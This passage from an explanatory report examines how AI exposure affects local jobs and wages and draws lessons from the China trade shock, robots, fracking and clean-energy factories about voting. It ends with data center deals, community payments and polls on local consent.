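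Huang's local estimates also imply a national effect that is very hard to believe. In a model of the national economy that Huang built to match them, output rises by 2.3% to 5.5% when one more company in every thousand adopts AI. The local estimates may reflect other changes in the industries that adopted AI early, though Huang did account for robots and import competition, and AI exposure did not predict how the zones had fared before 2010.

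Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, also found lower employment in exposed commuting zones between 2000 and 2020. Low-skill and production workers lost the most, while employment rose among the highest earners and in science and technology jobs. Unlike Huang, they measured exposure by the growth of AI-related professions. The agreement between two different measures makes the overall result more credible, although both studies compare similar places over similar years.

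In *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (June 2026) report the opposite pattern for wages, which are about 2.7% higher in regions with one standard deviation more AI exposure, with little difference in employment. They also find that older kinds of automation reduce employment, especially in rural regions. But they call their 120 regions an "illustrative calibration" and don't name a country or a dataset, so their numbers are best treated as a worked example of such a pattern and are much weaker evidence than Huang's.

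Average wages can rise while employment falls. Imagine a town where 60 people earn $40,000 and 40 earn $100,000, so the average is $64,000. If ten of the lower-paid workers lose their jobs, the average rises to about $66,700, even though nobody got a raise. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found job losses of this kind. In Huang's data, average wages fell, so any such effect must have been too small to outweigh lower pay.

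The type of AI could explain the rest of the difference. A driverless warehouse vehicle replaces a driver, while a program that helps analysts work faster can raise their pay. Tran and colleagues measure exposure by occupation, which gives more weight to analysts. The wage gain could disappear as AI gets better at doing the analyst's whole job.

None of these comparisons shows whether the country as a whole gained or lost. If AI makes everyone richer and people spend more, employment can rise everywhere but by less in exposed places, and Huang's estimate would still be negative. National employment in Huang's model rises under optimistic assumptions about how much money AI saves and falls under less optimistic ones.

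### Why equally exposed places may fare differently

How much harm a place suffers will also depend on how easily its workers can find other work. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change occupation over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and almost half have no clear route to a new occupation. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid 40% of jobs, largely in office support, retail and transportation.

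Savings therefore matter a great deal for workers in exposed jobs, such as software engineers and office clerks. An engineer with a year's pay in the bank can wait for a good offer, but a clerk who needs a certificate to work in healthcare may have to pay for the course while earning nothing. The Seattle Focal reports that office and administrative jobs make up the largest share of exposed employment in Washington State, even though Seattle is better known for its engineers.

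Whether AI hurts younger or older workers more may depend on how companies cut jobs. So far, they have mostly reduced hiring, which protects people who already have jobs and harms those just starting out. The effects should appear first in college towns and cities that attract young graduates. If companies begin to lay people off, older workers could do worse, because they have fewer working years left to earn back the cost of retraining.

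Workers in small labor markets have fewer other employers to turn to. Tran and colleagues argue that rural workers have fewer vacancies to choose from and that new kinds of work tend to appear in cities. Their calibration doesn't test this, but the argument fits the China shock, when most manufacturing workers stayed in places where jobs like theirs were disappearing.

Call centers and back offices are a particular risk for small cities. Suppose one call center provides 1,500 of a city's 30,000 jobs, while a metro area with a million jobs has 50,000 customer service workers at hundreds of companies. These workers are 5% of employment in both places, so they add the same amount to each exposure score. But if one company replaces its call-center staff with AI, the small city could lose all 1,500 jobs in a few months. If Bartik and Sotherland's local multiplier also applies to job losses, the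 city would lose another 450 to 1,200 jobs.

The retraining estimates are national, so identifying the most vulnerable places takes some inference. According to Sellers, Lexington Park, Maryland, and Los Angeles both score about 50 on Indeed's index. But Los Angeles has many industries, while Lexington Park's technical jobs depend heavily on a naval air station. Huntsville, Alabama, which specializes in aerospace research, scores only slightly lower. Engineers in Lexington Park and Huntsville probably have more savings than call-center workers, so their capacity to adapt is low mainly because they may have to leave town to find similar work if the government and its contractors need fewer of them.

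## How trade and robot shocks changed places and their votes

No city has yet lost most of its office work to AI, so nobody knows how its residents would vote afterwards. The closest precedents are the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s and the spread of industrial robots, both of which hit factory work. Economists have followed the affected places for nearly two decades, long enough to see who recovered and how elections changed.

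### From imports to closed factories

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010 (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, *Importing Political Polarization?*, 2020). American makers of furniture, textiles and home electronics lost customers to cheaper imports, and many factories closed. In their 2025 essay on the China shock, Autor and colleagues estimate that this competition eliminated 1.5 million to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline in factory work. The loss would have been hard to notice if it had been spread evenly across the country, but the industries China competed with were clustered in particular areas, which took most of the damage.

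House prices and local tax revenue also fell in the affected areas, and local governments cut services, which may have made these places less attractive to new employers. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence of more crime, more deaths from risky behavior and more children living in poverty.

### Places recovered, but the original workers did not

*Places versus people* uses Census Bureau records to follow commuting zones and individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table shows the effect of being one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese imports. More than a third of manufacturing workers faced a shock at least that large. The job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

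| Outcome, relative to less exposed zones | By 2010 | By 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of adults with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | About −1 |

Factories employed 10.6% of working-age adults in 2000, so a loss of 1.4 points was about one factory job in seven. The lost factory jobs never came back, but by 2019 growth in other jobs had more than made up for them.

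The last two rows are consistent because population grew faster than employment. Suppose 70,000 of a zone's 100,000 adults have jobs. If the zone gains 2,100 jobs and 5,000 adults, 72,100 of its 105,000 adults have jobs, and the share with jobs falls from 70% to 68.7%.

More than half of the new jobs were in healthcare and education, and many of the others were in shops and restaurants. About two-thirds of the net gain was in the lowest-paid third of jobs, and almost three-quarters went to women. Autor and colleagues suggest a possible explanation that still needs testing: retired factory workers helped create demand for these services, because Social Security and Medicare pay for their living costs and medical care wherever they live.

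Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly. Low- and middle-paid workers became less likely to have a job. Only the best-paid third had nearly caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019.

### Exposed districts lost their moderates

The 2020 study by Autor and colleagues tests whether this damage changed American politics. It uses a shift-share measure of each commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports, with an instrument that combines other rich countries' imports from China with local job shares from ten years earlier. It also adjusts for how much manufacturing each zone had, so in effect it compares a furniture-making area with an equally industrial area whose products China didn't export much.

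Congressional districts often cut across commuting zones, so the study divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county and one district. The table compares places at the 75th percentile of exposure with places at the 25th.

| Outcome | Period | Difference in more exposed places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5 points |
| Campaign contributions from liberal donors | 2002–2010 | +35% |
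| Campaign contributions from moderate donors | 2002–2010 | No clear change |
| Campaign contributions from conservative donors | 2002–2010 | +23% |
| Turnout of registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–2010 | +12 points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–2016 | +13 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1 point |

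Moderate Democrats lost the most, and in mostly white areas conservative Republicans replaced them. In areas where most residents were Hispanic or nonwhite, exposure raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points, and almost all of that gain came from moderate Democrats. Republicans gained seats overall because mostly white districts are far more common, and because replacing a moderate Democrat with a liberal one doesn't change the party balance.

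Exposure raised the chance of a Republican win by 12 points but had no clear effect on the Republican share of the House vote. Republicans seem to have gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points can decide a seat, while Democrats gained votes in districts that were already safe for one party. That probably explains both results, though the estimates for each kind of district are imprecise.

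Autor and colleagues call their results "strong though not definitive evidence" of an ideological realignment, which seems about right. Several of the main estimates, including those for conservative Republicans and the presidential vote, are only marginally significant. Autor and colleagues also warn that splitting the districts by racial and ethnic majority raises the risk of a false positive, and only 62 of the 432 districts were mostly Hispanic or nonwhite. But television audiences, donations and election results come from separate sources, and all show moderates losing ground or conservatives gaining it.

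Some of the shift could have come from different people voting rather than residents changing their minds, but this is unlikely to explain most of it. Exposed areas lost young adults after 2001 but had regained them by 2010, when the Republican gains first appeared. Many of the later arrivals were immigrants, who can't vote until they become citizens.

Even a one-point change in the presidential vote can decide a close election. According to a related note by the same authors, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and with them the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as much. This calculation assumes that the China shock affected the election only by shifting local votes between the parties, but Republicans might have nominated a different candidate if fewer factories had closed.

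### Voters moved toward the party that opposed trade

*Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2021) found that exposed counties moved toward Democrats at first. It measured exposure through tariffs instead of imports. Before 2000, Congress had to approve China's low tariffs every year. If it had refused, the average tariff would have jumped from about 4% to 34%, and this risk discouraged companies from moving production to China. A law passed in 2000 made the low tariffs permanent. Counties were more exposed if the threatened increase had been large for the products they made.

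In the decade after the law, the Democratic share of the House vote rose by 2.2 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, relative to the 1990s. This advantage peaked in 2008 and had disappeared by 2016. Che and colleagues found no significant effect on presidential voting or turnout.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Che and colleagues start in 1992, early enough to capture the initial move toward Democrats. The 2020 study starts its House analysis in 2002 and finds no effect on which party won until 2010. Both find that exposed areas moved toward Republicans in the 2010s.

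Che and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in the parties' positions on trade. They compared Democrats and Republicans who had narrowly won their seats, because their districts should be similar in most other ways. In the early 2000s, the Democrats were significantly more likely to vote to restrict trade. After 2010, when the Tea Party movement brought many opponents of trade agreements into the Republican Party, Republicans voted to restrict trade about as often as Democrats, or more often. Donald Trump then ran for president on a promise of steep tariffs.

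This suggests that job losses don't by themselves push a place to the left or the right, and that voters turn to whichever party seems to offer a remedy. But few voters follow individual votes in Congress, and this explanation doesn't account for why white and nonwhite areas responded differently. The 2020 study mentions two theories that might explain the difference. One is that economic losses make racial groups compete for government help. The other is that these losses strengthen people's attachment to their own group, which politicians can exploit.

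Job losses also changed how members of Congress voted. The 2020 study cites Feigenbaum and Hall, who found that import competition increased support for protectionist bills by the same amount in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and by about twice as much in competitive ones. Che and colleagues say the same research found that voting this way protected incumbents from challengers. A shock can therefore change policy even when the same party keeps the seat.

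A remedy can win votes even if it doesn't work. Autor and colleagues report that Trump's tariffs of 2018 and 2019 raised consumer prices and didn't bring the promised factory jobs. Voters in the places the tariffs protected still became more likely to support him in 2020. They may have valued the attempt or believed that the jobs would come later.

### What robots did to jobs and campaigns

The previous section's estimate of robots' effect on local employment comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. By that estimate, adding 70 robots to a zone with 100,000 adults and 70,000 workers would reduce employment by 200 jobs, or about three jobs per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in European industries as an instrument.

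Robots don't always reduce total employment. *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (2026) cites a study of Germany by Dauth and colleagues, in which growth in service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost to robots. As with the China shock, the people who lost factory jobs weren't necessarily the ones who got the new jobs.

Most of the political evidence links these shocks to support for the right. *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Frey and colleagues linking robots to support for Trump, and work by Anelli and colleagues linking them to more right-leaning political preferences in Europe. To test whether politicians responded, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues compare 2016 campaign visits across 722 commuting zones, also using European robot adoption as an instrument.

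Trump visited places with more robots more often in the last weeks of the campaign. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure was associated with about 0.45 more visits in November, when the average zone received 0.29, and about 0.8 more in October. Clinton's visits showed no such pattern. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the draft's introduction gives larger figures of 0.7 and 1.03 visits for each additional robot per thousand workers. The different units can't fully explain the gap, because they would have raised both figures by the same proportion.

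Trump may also have gone to these places because the race there was close. Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin have many robots, but a candidate would have gone to these swing states in the last weeks anyway. Petrova and colleagues adjust for region, population and industry, but not for how close the race was.

They also found that House members from areas with a lot of manufacturing had slightly more conservative voting records if their areas had more robots. The difference was 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, too small to explain much of what happened in Congress. Across all areas, they found no clear relationship between robots and voting records.

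### Why machines got less of the blame

In June 2016, at a metal recycling plant in Monessen, Pennsylvania, Trump accused politicians of moving jobs and factories "to Mexico and overseas." He didn't mention machines in the passage that Petrova and colleagues quote.

Most voters weren't thinking about machines either. When the American National Election Studies, a large national survey, asked people that year to name the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Yet workers whose jobs were at higher risk of computerization were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and immigration, even after accounting for their party and education. They may have blamed foreigners for job insecurity that machines caused, but the survey can't prove this, because they may have had other reasons for their views.

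In three experiments by Baobao Zhang, telling people about automation at work didn't reduce their opposition to globalization or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for new technology (*No rage against machines*, Berkman Klein Center, 2019). This suggests that ignorance about automation doesn't fully explain their views, though a short message in a survey may be too weak to change long-held opinions.

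*Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* (Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc) offers another explanation for why trade and automation affect politics differently. When a company moves a factory abroad, foreign workers visibly gain what local workers lose, but no such group gains when a company buys a robot. Politicians can also campaign on a simple remedy for trade losses, while few Americans want less technology. In the 2011 World Values Survey, only 6.9% said that more emphasis on developing technology would be a bad thing.

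Bisbee and Rosendorff (2021), in *Anti-Globalization Sentiment*, found that import shocks turned workers with insecure jobs against globalization. They define job insecurity by how far away other suitable jobs are, both in distance and in the tasks they involve. A machinist with three similar employers nearby has less to fear from an import surge than one whose skills are useful only at the local plant.

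### Long decline and local colleges

A shock may also have a larger political effect in a place that was already declining. The economic geographer Andrés Rodríguez-Pose attributes much of the recent populist vote in Europe and the United States to the long decline of places, more than to the poverty of individual voters. In his account, people in old industrial towns and shrinking rural regions have been told for decades to move to big cities because the future is there. Many stayed, and eventually voted against a political system that had given up on their towns. This fits the China shock, in which factory workers mostly stayed where they were. But declining places also tend to have older residents and fewer graduates, so it is hard to separate the effect of decline from the effect of who lives there.

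Lastra-Anadón, Scheve and Stasavage (2025) found that technological change did less damage to incomes in American counties that had invested more in higher education, according to PoliSciData's *Local Colleges Cushion Automation's Blow*. Public support for spending on higher education was also stronger in those counties. The researchers think people learn from seeing education work, but mainly in communities that already believed in it. Since counties that invest in colleges differ from others in many ways, the study doesn't show that a new college would protect a struggling town. It also concerns technology that favored educated workers, and AI may not favor them.

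### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI is spreading faster than Chinese imports did, judging by how quickly Texas companies have adopted it. But companies can adopt AI without cutting jobs, and so far the clearest sign of harm is weaker hiring of young people. If large job losses do come quickly, fewer workers will be able to do what most factory workers did and stay in their jobs until retirement. The political response could still be slow. The China shock was largely over by 2008, but Republicans didn't start winning more seats in exposed districts until 2010.

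The geography of AI exposure is less like that of the trade shock. According to the 2020 study, trade hit a particular set of factory areas, while technological change has affected both rich cities and factory towns. AI exposure is also widely spread, so AI is less likely to devastate a few regions, though a town that depends on one call center or back office could still be hit hard. It is also less likely that dozens of members of Congress will represent districts where AI is the main economic issue.

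Some of the places now exposed to AI gained jobs from the China shock. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that many companies cut production in lower-wage areas, especially in the South, and expanded design, management and marketing in well-educated cities. AI can now do part of that office work.

Nearly all the factory jobs lost to Chinese imports had belonged to people without a college degree, but software engineers are exposed to AI as well as office clerks. The best-paid factory workers eventually recovered, which is a hopeful sign for engineers with savings. Low-paid clerks look more like the factory workers who didn't recover. Graduates also vote and donate more than other Americans, so fewer losses among them may be enough to get a politician's attention.

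They are also more likely to move. Autor and colleagues cite older research showing that less-educated workers rarely leave after a downturn. If laid-off analysts leave San Francisco for cheaper cities, it is less likely to become the kind of long-suffering place that Rodríguez-Pose describes. Their discontent could instead show up in elections in places that lost few jobs to AI.

The China shock also reduced manufacturing employment largely through weak hiring, which is harder to see than a closed factory. More than half of the long-run fall in exposed areas came from fewer young people starting factory work. The loss was mostly gradual, but closed plants gave voters a visible explanation for it.

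AI could attract more blame than robots did, because its winners include a few famous companies and their owners, and its data centers are highly visible. The share of people who blame data centers for higher electricity prices has already risen quickly. If Che and colleagues are right, the effect on elections will depend on whether one party offers a more convincing remedy than the other. If both parties offer similar remedies, as they did on trade by 2016, the main effect may be on how members of Congress vote on AI bills.

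## Whether local investment and payments win support

Places that gain from AI could become a political force for faster development, just as places that lost factories became a force against trade. Two older theories of city politics, which Miklian (2026) summarizes in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, predict this. In 1976 the sociologist Harvey Molotch described an alliance of landowners, developers and officials who profit when land is used more intensively. In 1981 the political scientist Paul Peterson argued that local governments compete for investment because companies and workers can leave and take the tax base with them. Together, the theories predict that the landowners, developers, unions, utilities and officials who gain from local development will form a growth coalition to press for it.

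These groups have an advantage because each member has a lot to gain. Suppose a landowner can make $20 million by selling a farm for a data center, while 10,000 households would each pay $50 a year more for electricity. The landowner has good reason to hire a lawyer, but few households would give up an evening to save $50 a year.

Data centers don't fit this pattern perfectly, because some of the harm also falls on a few people. A family next to a new power line may have as much reason to organize as the landowner. Miklian also notes that a company's threat to build elsewhere sways officials who want the revenue, but not residents who don't want the project nearby.

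### Who stood to gain in De Soto, Kansas

De Soto, a small city near Kansas City, has most of the groups that the theories describe. In August 2025 its council approved a data center campus that Beale Infrastructure will build for more than $3 billion. Mayor Rick Walker sees the revenue as a chance to grow the city, according to KCUR's *De Soto mayor welcomes data center growth* (2026). A second developer, Digital Realty, then bought 1,400 acres nearby, according to Johnson County Post's *De Soto could get a second data center* (2026).

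The table lists what each group could expect. The tax terms come from the City of De Soto's *Data Center Campus Project*, and the cap on fees comes from the city's summary of its agreement with Beale. The job figures are the developers' own, reported in Schoenig's *At what cost and at what benefit*.

| Group | Expected gain |
| --- | --- |
| Landowners | Payment for 1,400 acres |
| Beale Infrastructure | Up to 10 years of property tax relief on each building; no sales tax on construction purchases |
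| Construction workers | More than 800 jobs at Beale's site and 2,500 at Digital Realty's |
| Electric utility | Sales to two very large customers |
| City government | Up to $5.5 million a year in franchise fees, rising by 1.5% a year |
| Local nonprofits | A $250,000 fund from Beale |

Schools and other local services get much less than they would from ordinary property tax. During the tax relief, Beale pays $0.405 per square foot, which the city shares with the county, the fire district and the school district. If the four planned buildings had 250,000 square feet each, Beale would pay about $405,000 in total in the first year. The fund for nonprofits, which Beale Infrastructure (2026) announced in May, equals less than 0.01% of the cost of the campus.

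Residents at a June 2026 meeting were less enthusiastic than the mayor. Many speakers opposed both projects, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *A second major data center project has been proposed in De Soto*, and one objected that the sites were within two miles of local schools. Miklian cites research finding that residents who speak at public meetings about data centers tend to support them less than local officials do. But homeowners with free time are overrepresented at such meetings.

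### Fracking moved votes toward the party that supported it

The best evidence that a local boom can change elections comes from fracking, which made it profitable to extract gas and oil from shale rock after 2003. Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan (2016), in *Voter Preferences and Political Change*, compared areas with and without shale drilling in seven states between 1996 and 2012. In simplified form, their model is

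R_it = α_t + c_i + β × log(1 + W_it)

where R_it is the Republican share of the vote in area *i* at election *t*, and W_it is the number of shale wells. The term α_t captures swings that affected all areas in that election, and c_i captures the area's usual leaning. For House elections, β was 0.865. In districts with drilling, log(1 + W) averaged 3.7, compared with zero before the boom, so the estimated effect is 0.865 × 3.7, or 3.2 percentage points.

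The gain was 4.5 points where a Democrat held the seat, with no clear gain where a Republican did. A boom also made a Democratic seat 23 points more likely to change hands. Fedaseyeu and colleagues link shale development to 17 seats that moved from Democrats to Republicans.

Companies might have drilled first in places that were already becoming more Republican. To rule this out, Fedaseyeu and colleagues used an instrument based on how much shale lies under each area, and got similar results, although some were no longer statistically significant. In exit polls, people who called themselves Democrats were also more likely to vote Republican in drilling areas, so the arrival of conservative newcomers can't explain the whole change.

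The 17 seats may still overstate the effect. Shale areas are more rural than the areas they were compared with, and rural voters in states such as Arkansas and West Virginia were leaving the Democratic Party in the same years for other reasons. The results mostly held when Fedaseyeu and colleagues looked only at areas that eventually had a boom, but the estimate for governors' elections was no longer statistically significant.

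Fracking had several advantages over data centers in winning political support. Many families owned the gas under their land. In the Haynesville Shale in Louisiana and Texas, companies paid $10,000 to $30,000 an acre to sign a lease, plus a quarter of the value of any gas. At the lower price, a family with ten acres would get $100,000 before anyone drilled. Voters who wanted drilling also knew which party to choose, since 66% of Republicans supported fracking in 2012, compared with 26% of Democrats.

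Even so, the support may have come more from wealthy residents than from ordinary voters. *Voters and Donors* finds that fracking reduced turnout and increased political donations, and that both changes helped Republicans. It suggests that donors received more of the economic gains without living with the disruption.

Individual members of Congress hardly changed their positions after a boom. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most liberal, the voting records of representatives from drilling districts fell by about 14 points, but the same person's record changed by only about 2 points. The fall came mostly from voters replacing their representatives. Chinese import competition, by contrast, led sitting members to vote for more protection.

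### Clean-energy and chip factories won few votes

The Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law President Biden signed in 2022, was an attempt to create a coalition like the one fracking had built. It gave tax credits to companies that built factories for batteries, solar panels and other clean-energy products. Its designers hoped the workers and towns that benefited would defend the law.

Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd found no such effect in the 2024 election, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?* They compared voters in counties that got new clean-energy factories with voters in similar counties that didn't, and all their estimates of the effect on support for Kamala Harris were close to zero.

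To find out why, they interviewed people near two Ford battery plants, in Calhoun County, Michigan, and Hardin County, Kentucky. The companies had promised one job for every 78 residents in Calhoun and one for every 22 in Hardin. Nearly all the interviewees agreed that the jobs mattered. But local leaders gave most of the credit to their state governments, which had bought land and offered incentives, and many thought the plants would survive without federal help. That was partly true, since Ford had announced the Kentucky plant before the law passed.

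Construction and electrical unions did see the connection, and their members came to county meetings to support the Michigan plant, much as growth-coalition theory predicts. But the rural area had few union members, and the plant's future factory workers couldn't organize because the company hadn't hired them yet. Opponents already lived there, and in August 2024 three challengers who criticized local officials for supporting the plant won seats on the Marshall Township board by wide margins.

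Hardin County had no similar revolt, perhaps because local officials had little part in the decision. The state had bought the land two decades earlier, so opponents had no local official to hold responsible and vote out.

Dustin Tingley and colleagues also found that people who benefited locally from clean-energy investment often failed to credit the federal lawmakers responsible, as DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*. Investment may make people like solar panels or batteries more without making them vote for the party that subsidized them.

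There is less evidence on chip plants. *Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*, from Center for American Progress Action, found that Harris did slightly better in counties that received more money from the climate, infrastructure and chip laws, which the group supports. The comparison combines all three laws, so it is weak evidence about chip plants alone. Enormous chip investments didn't keep Maricopa County, Arizona, Democratic. It voted for Biden in 2020 and for Trump in 2024. But the whole country moved toward Trump in 2024, so the plants may still have had some effect.

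### The 2025 vote on clean-energy tax credits

Representatives might protect a local investment even if their voters don't reward it. In 2025, congressional Republicans tested this by proposing to end many of the climate law's tax credits early. No Republican had voted for the law, but districts that favored Trump in 2020 had received three times as much clean-energy and manufacturing investment as districts that favored Biden, according to *See How Inflation Reduction Act Affecting Your Community* (Kommenda, Osaka and Muyskens, 2024).

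In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their colleagues to preserve the credits. But in July the House passed the cuts by 218 votes to 214. Only two Republicans voted no, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, and they objected mainly to the bill's effects on the deficit and on Medicaid. At least 19 of the 21 who signed the letter therefore voted for the cuts, as did the Republicans who represented the two Ford plants.

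This is strong evidence that local investment doesn't reliably overcome party loyalty, but it's an imprecise measure of how much members cared about the credits. The same bill extended Trump's tax cuts, so saving the credits would have meant voting against the party's most important legislation of the year. The bill also kept much of the credit for making batteries and solar parts, while quickly ending the credits for electric car buyers. Members may have protected factories in their districts without defending the policy as a whole.

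### What has to happen before a gain wins support

Four conditions help explain why fracking won votes and battery plants didn't:

- Residents have to notice the gain. A royalty check is obvious, but Goetzel and colleagues argue that people barely see the taxes data centers pay or how their local governments spend the money.
- They have to connect the gain with the policy or the party behind it. People near the Ford plants mostly credited their states.
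- They have to expect it to last. In December 2025 Ford announced that both plants would move away from electric-car batteries and that it would lay off many of the Kentucky workers.
- They have to value it more than what they lose, such as quiet, farmland or the value of a house.

A project can lose most of its potential supporters before anyone considers its drawbacks. Suppose a data center lowers taxes for 100 residents, and 60 of them notice the change. If half of those 60 credit the data center, and half of that group expect the savings to last, only 15 potential supporters remain.

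Goetzel and colleagues propose making residents part-owners. Developers and other investors would put some of their shares in a local fund, which would pay out if the project succeeded. The payments would be easier to notice and trace to the project than a lower tax rate, but they would stop if the AI boom ended.

### Trump's dividend and the $10,000 offer

Paying residents cash is the simplest way to get them to notice a gain. In late September 2026, President Trump suggested that tech companies pay bonuses to teachers and dividends to residents near large data centers, according to IANS's *Trump pitches dividends from AI data centres* (2026). On October 21, he wrote that unpopular data centers had become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck," as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities* (2026). He gave no example and didn't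 say how much companies should pay or who would qualify, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026).

Politicians in both parties have encouraged similar deals. The office of Maryland's Democratic governor told counties to write "wish lists" for developers, and Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, proposed free electricity for towns that host data centers, according to Hoplamazian (2026) in *Want an animal shelter?*.

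Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, a former mining town where one in six residents lives in poverty, is the clearest test of a cash offer. NorthPoint Development cleared more than 1,200 acres there for a data center and has offered a $165 million fund that would pay for a police station and lower trash fees, among other things. The fund would also pay $10,000 to each of the township's 4,500 households, or $45 million in total, once the first building is running.

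Ed Negra, a retiree who lives above the site, calls the offer a bribe, according to eNCA's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026). Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher in the same gated community, says $10,000 is very little compared with the value his home could lose. On a $400,000 house, a 2.5% fall in value would cancel out the payment. Fasnacht acknowledges that the money would mean a lot to a struggling young couple. Retirees at a golf resort probably have more to lose and need the cash less than many others in the township, so their reactions don't show what most residents think.

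The offer also excludes residents of neighboring Sugarloaf Township, although they may have to live with a high-voltage line that would probably supply the data center. One couple there could lose part of their land to a transmission tower.

### Most voters in a national poll refused any amount

Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports a poll of 2,500 registered voters in early to mid October. Respondents could name the one-time payment they would accept in return for a data center near their home, or say that no amount was enough. More than half said no amount was enough. Among the others, the median was about $10,000, almost exactly what NorthPoint had offered.

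Taken literally, these answers mean that no payment would win over a majority of voters, because only a minority would accept payment at all. Offering $10,000 each would win over at most about a quarter of voters, because only half of that minority would accept that amount.

The average among those who named a price was $146,000, but a small group probably accounts for most of it. The survey accepted answers up to $999,999, and many people entered that figure. If everyone else had asked for $20,000 on average, about one in eight would have had to enter the maximum. Some of those who did may have meant that they would refuse any payment.

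The poll didn't ask whether people would accept a data center without a payment, so the answers don't show whether money changed anyone's mind in either direction. They therefore don't support Heatmap's conclusion that Trump's idea appears to have backfired.

### Why a payment can reduce consent

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear-waste repository there, and 50.8% said yes. When the researchers added that the government would pay each resident thousands of francs a year, support fell to 24.6%. They then raised the offer for people who had refused, and only one changed their mind.

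Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain this as the loss of a moral motive. The country had to put its waste somewhere, so some people felt a duty to accept it, and a payment made the decision feel like a sale. Someone accepts if

D + M > C

where D is the value of doing one's duty, M is the payment and C is the cost of living near the site. Suppose D is 100 and C is 90, so the person accepts without any payment. If an offer of 30 reduces the sense of duty to 50, the total is only 80, and the same person refuses.

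This explanation probably applies less well to data centers. Few people feel a duty to host a building for Amazon or Meta, so there is little sense of duty for a payment to destroy. An offer could instead make people suspect that the developer expects serious harm or is trying to buy officials. In Hazle Township, residents first learned of the project in late 2024, when they heard chainsaws, and the complaint about a bribe followed a dispute over that secrecy. A generous offer may make people who already distrust a developer distrust it more.

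### What communities do with real offers

People don't always do what they tell pollsters. They give up nothing by refusing a hypothetical payment, and those who name a high price may be bargaining. Real decisions about fracking suggest that money can matter when it goes to enough people. In New York, residents were more likely to win a local ban where few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases, according to research that Miklian cites.

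So far, though, decisions about data centers have matched the poll better than Trump's prediction. Voters rejected all 42 data center proposals on American ballots in November 2026, according to Miklian, although those votes didn't specifically test cash payments. A volunteer fire department in Osage County, Oklahoma, turned down $250,000 from Google, more than its annual budget, because of residents' concerns. In Saline, Michigan, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center. The mayor told Hoplamazian that he didn't think the money had changed many people's feelings, and residents were still asking him to stop the project.

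Ellendale, North Dakota, is a more favorable case for developers. Its mayor, Don Flaherty, didn't formally negotiate any benefits with the developer, Applied Digital, but he expects the town's tax base to grow from $3.5 million to $37 million within three years. Residents are also saving money on electricity because their utility sells so much power to the data center. But the project brought about 2,600 construction workers to a town of 1,100, and some rents doubled, which pushed families out. Flaherty thinks the benefits outweigh these problems, though families who had to leave may disagree.

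Many places now put such benefits in a contract. Anti-bribery laws make it hard for a local government to take money explicitly in return for approving a project, but it can require payments and protections connected to the harm a project may cause. Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) compares ten agreements, including these five:

| Place | Developer's payments | Tax terms |
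| --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million, including a fire station | No equipment tax for 5 years, then large discounts for 20 |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | No tax break in the agreement |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | No tax break in the agreement |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | Developer won't seek any tax breaks |

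The most visible payment can be a small part of the deal. Cedar Rapids will rebate about 29 times as much in taxes as it receives for its community fund. The city could still gain overall, because the developer would pay nearly half of an expected $1 billion in property tax and might not have come without the rebate.

These agreements show that officials accepted the terms, but not whether residents wanted the data centers. They may do more to protect a community from harm than to win its approval. Lancaster's agreement limits water use to 20,000 gallons a day and requires clean energy. A bank guarantee also secures its $20 million, so the city's funds should get the money even if the developer fails to pay. In Pima County, Arizona, by contrast, the developer can choose whether to make the payments it has projected.

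## Local opposition to data centers and what it has stopped

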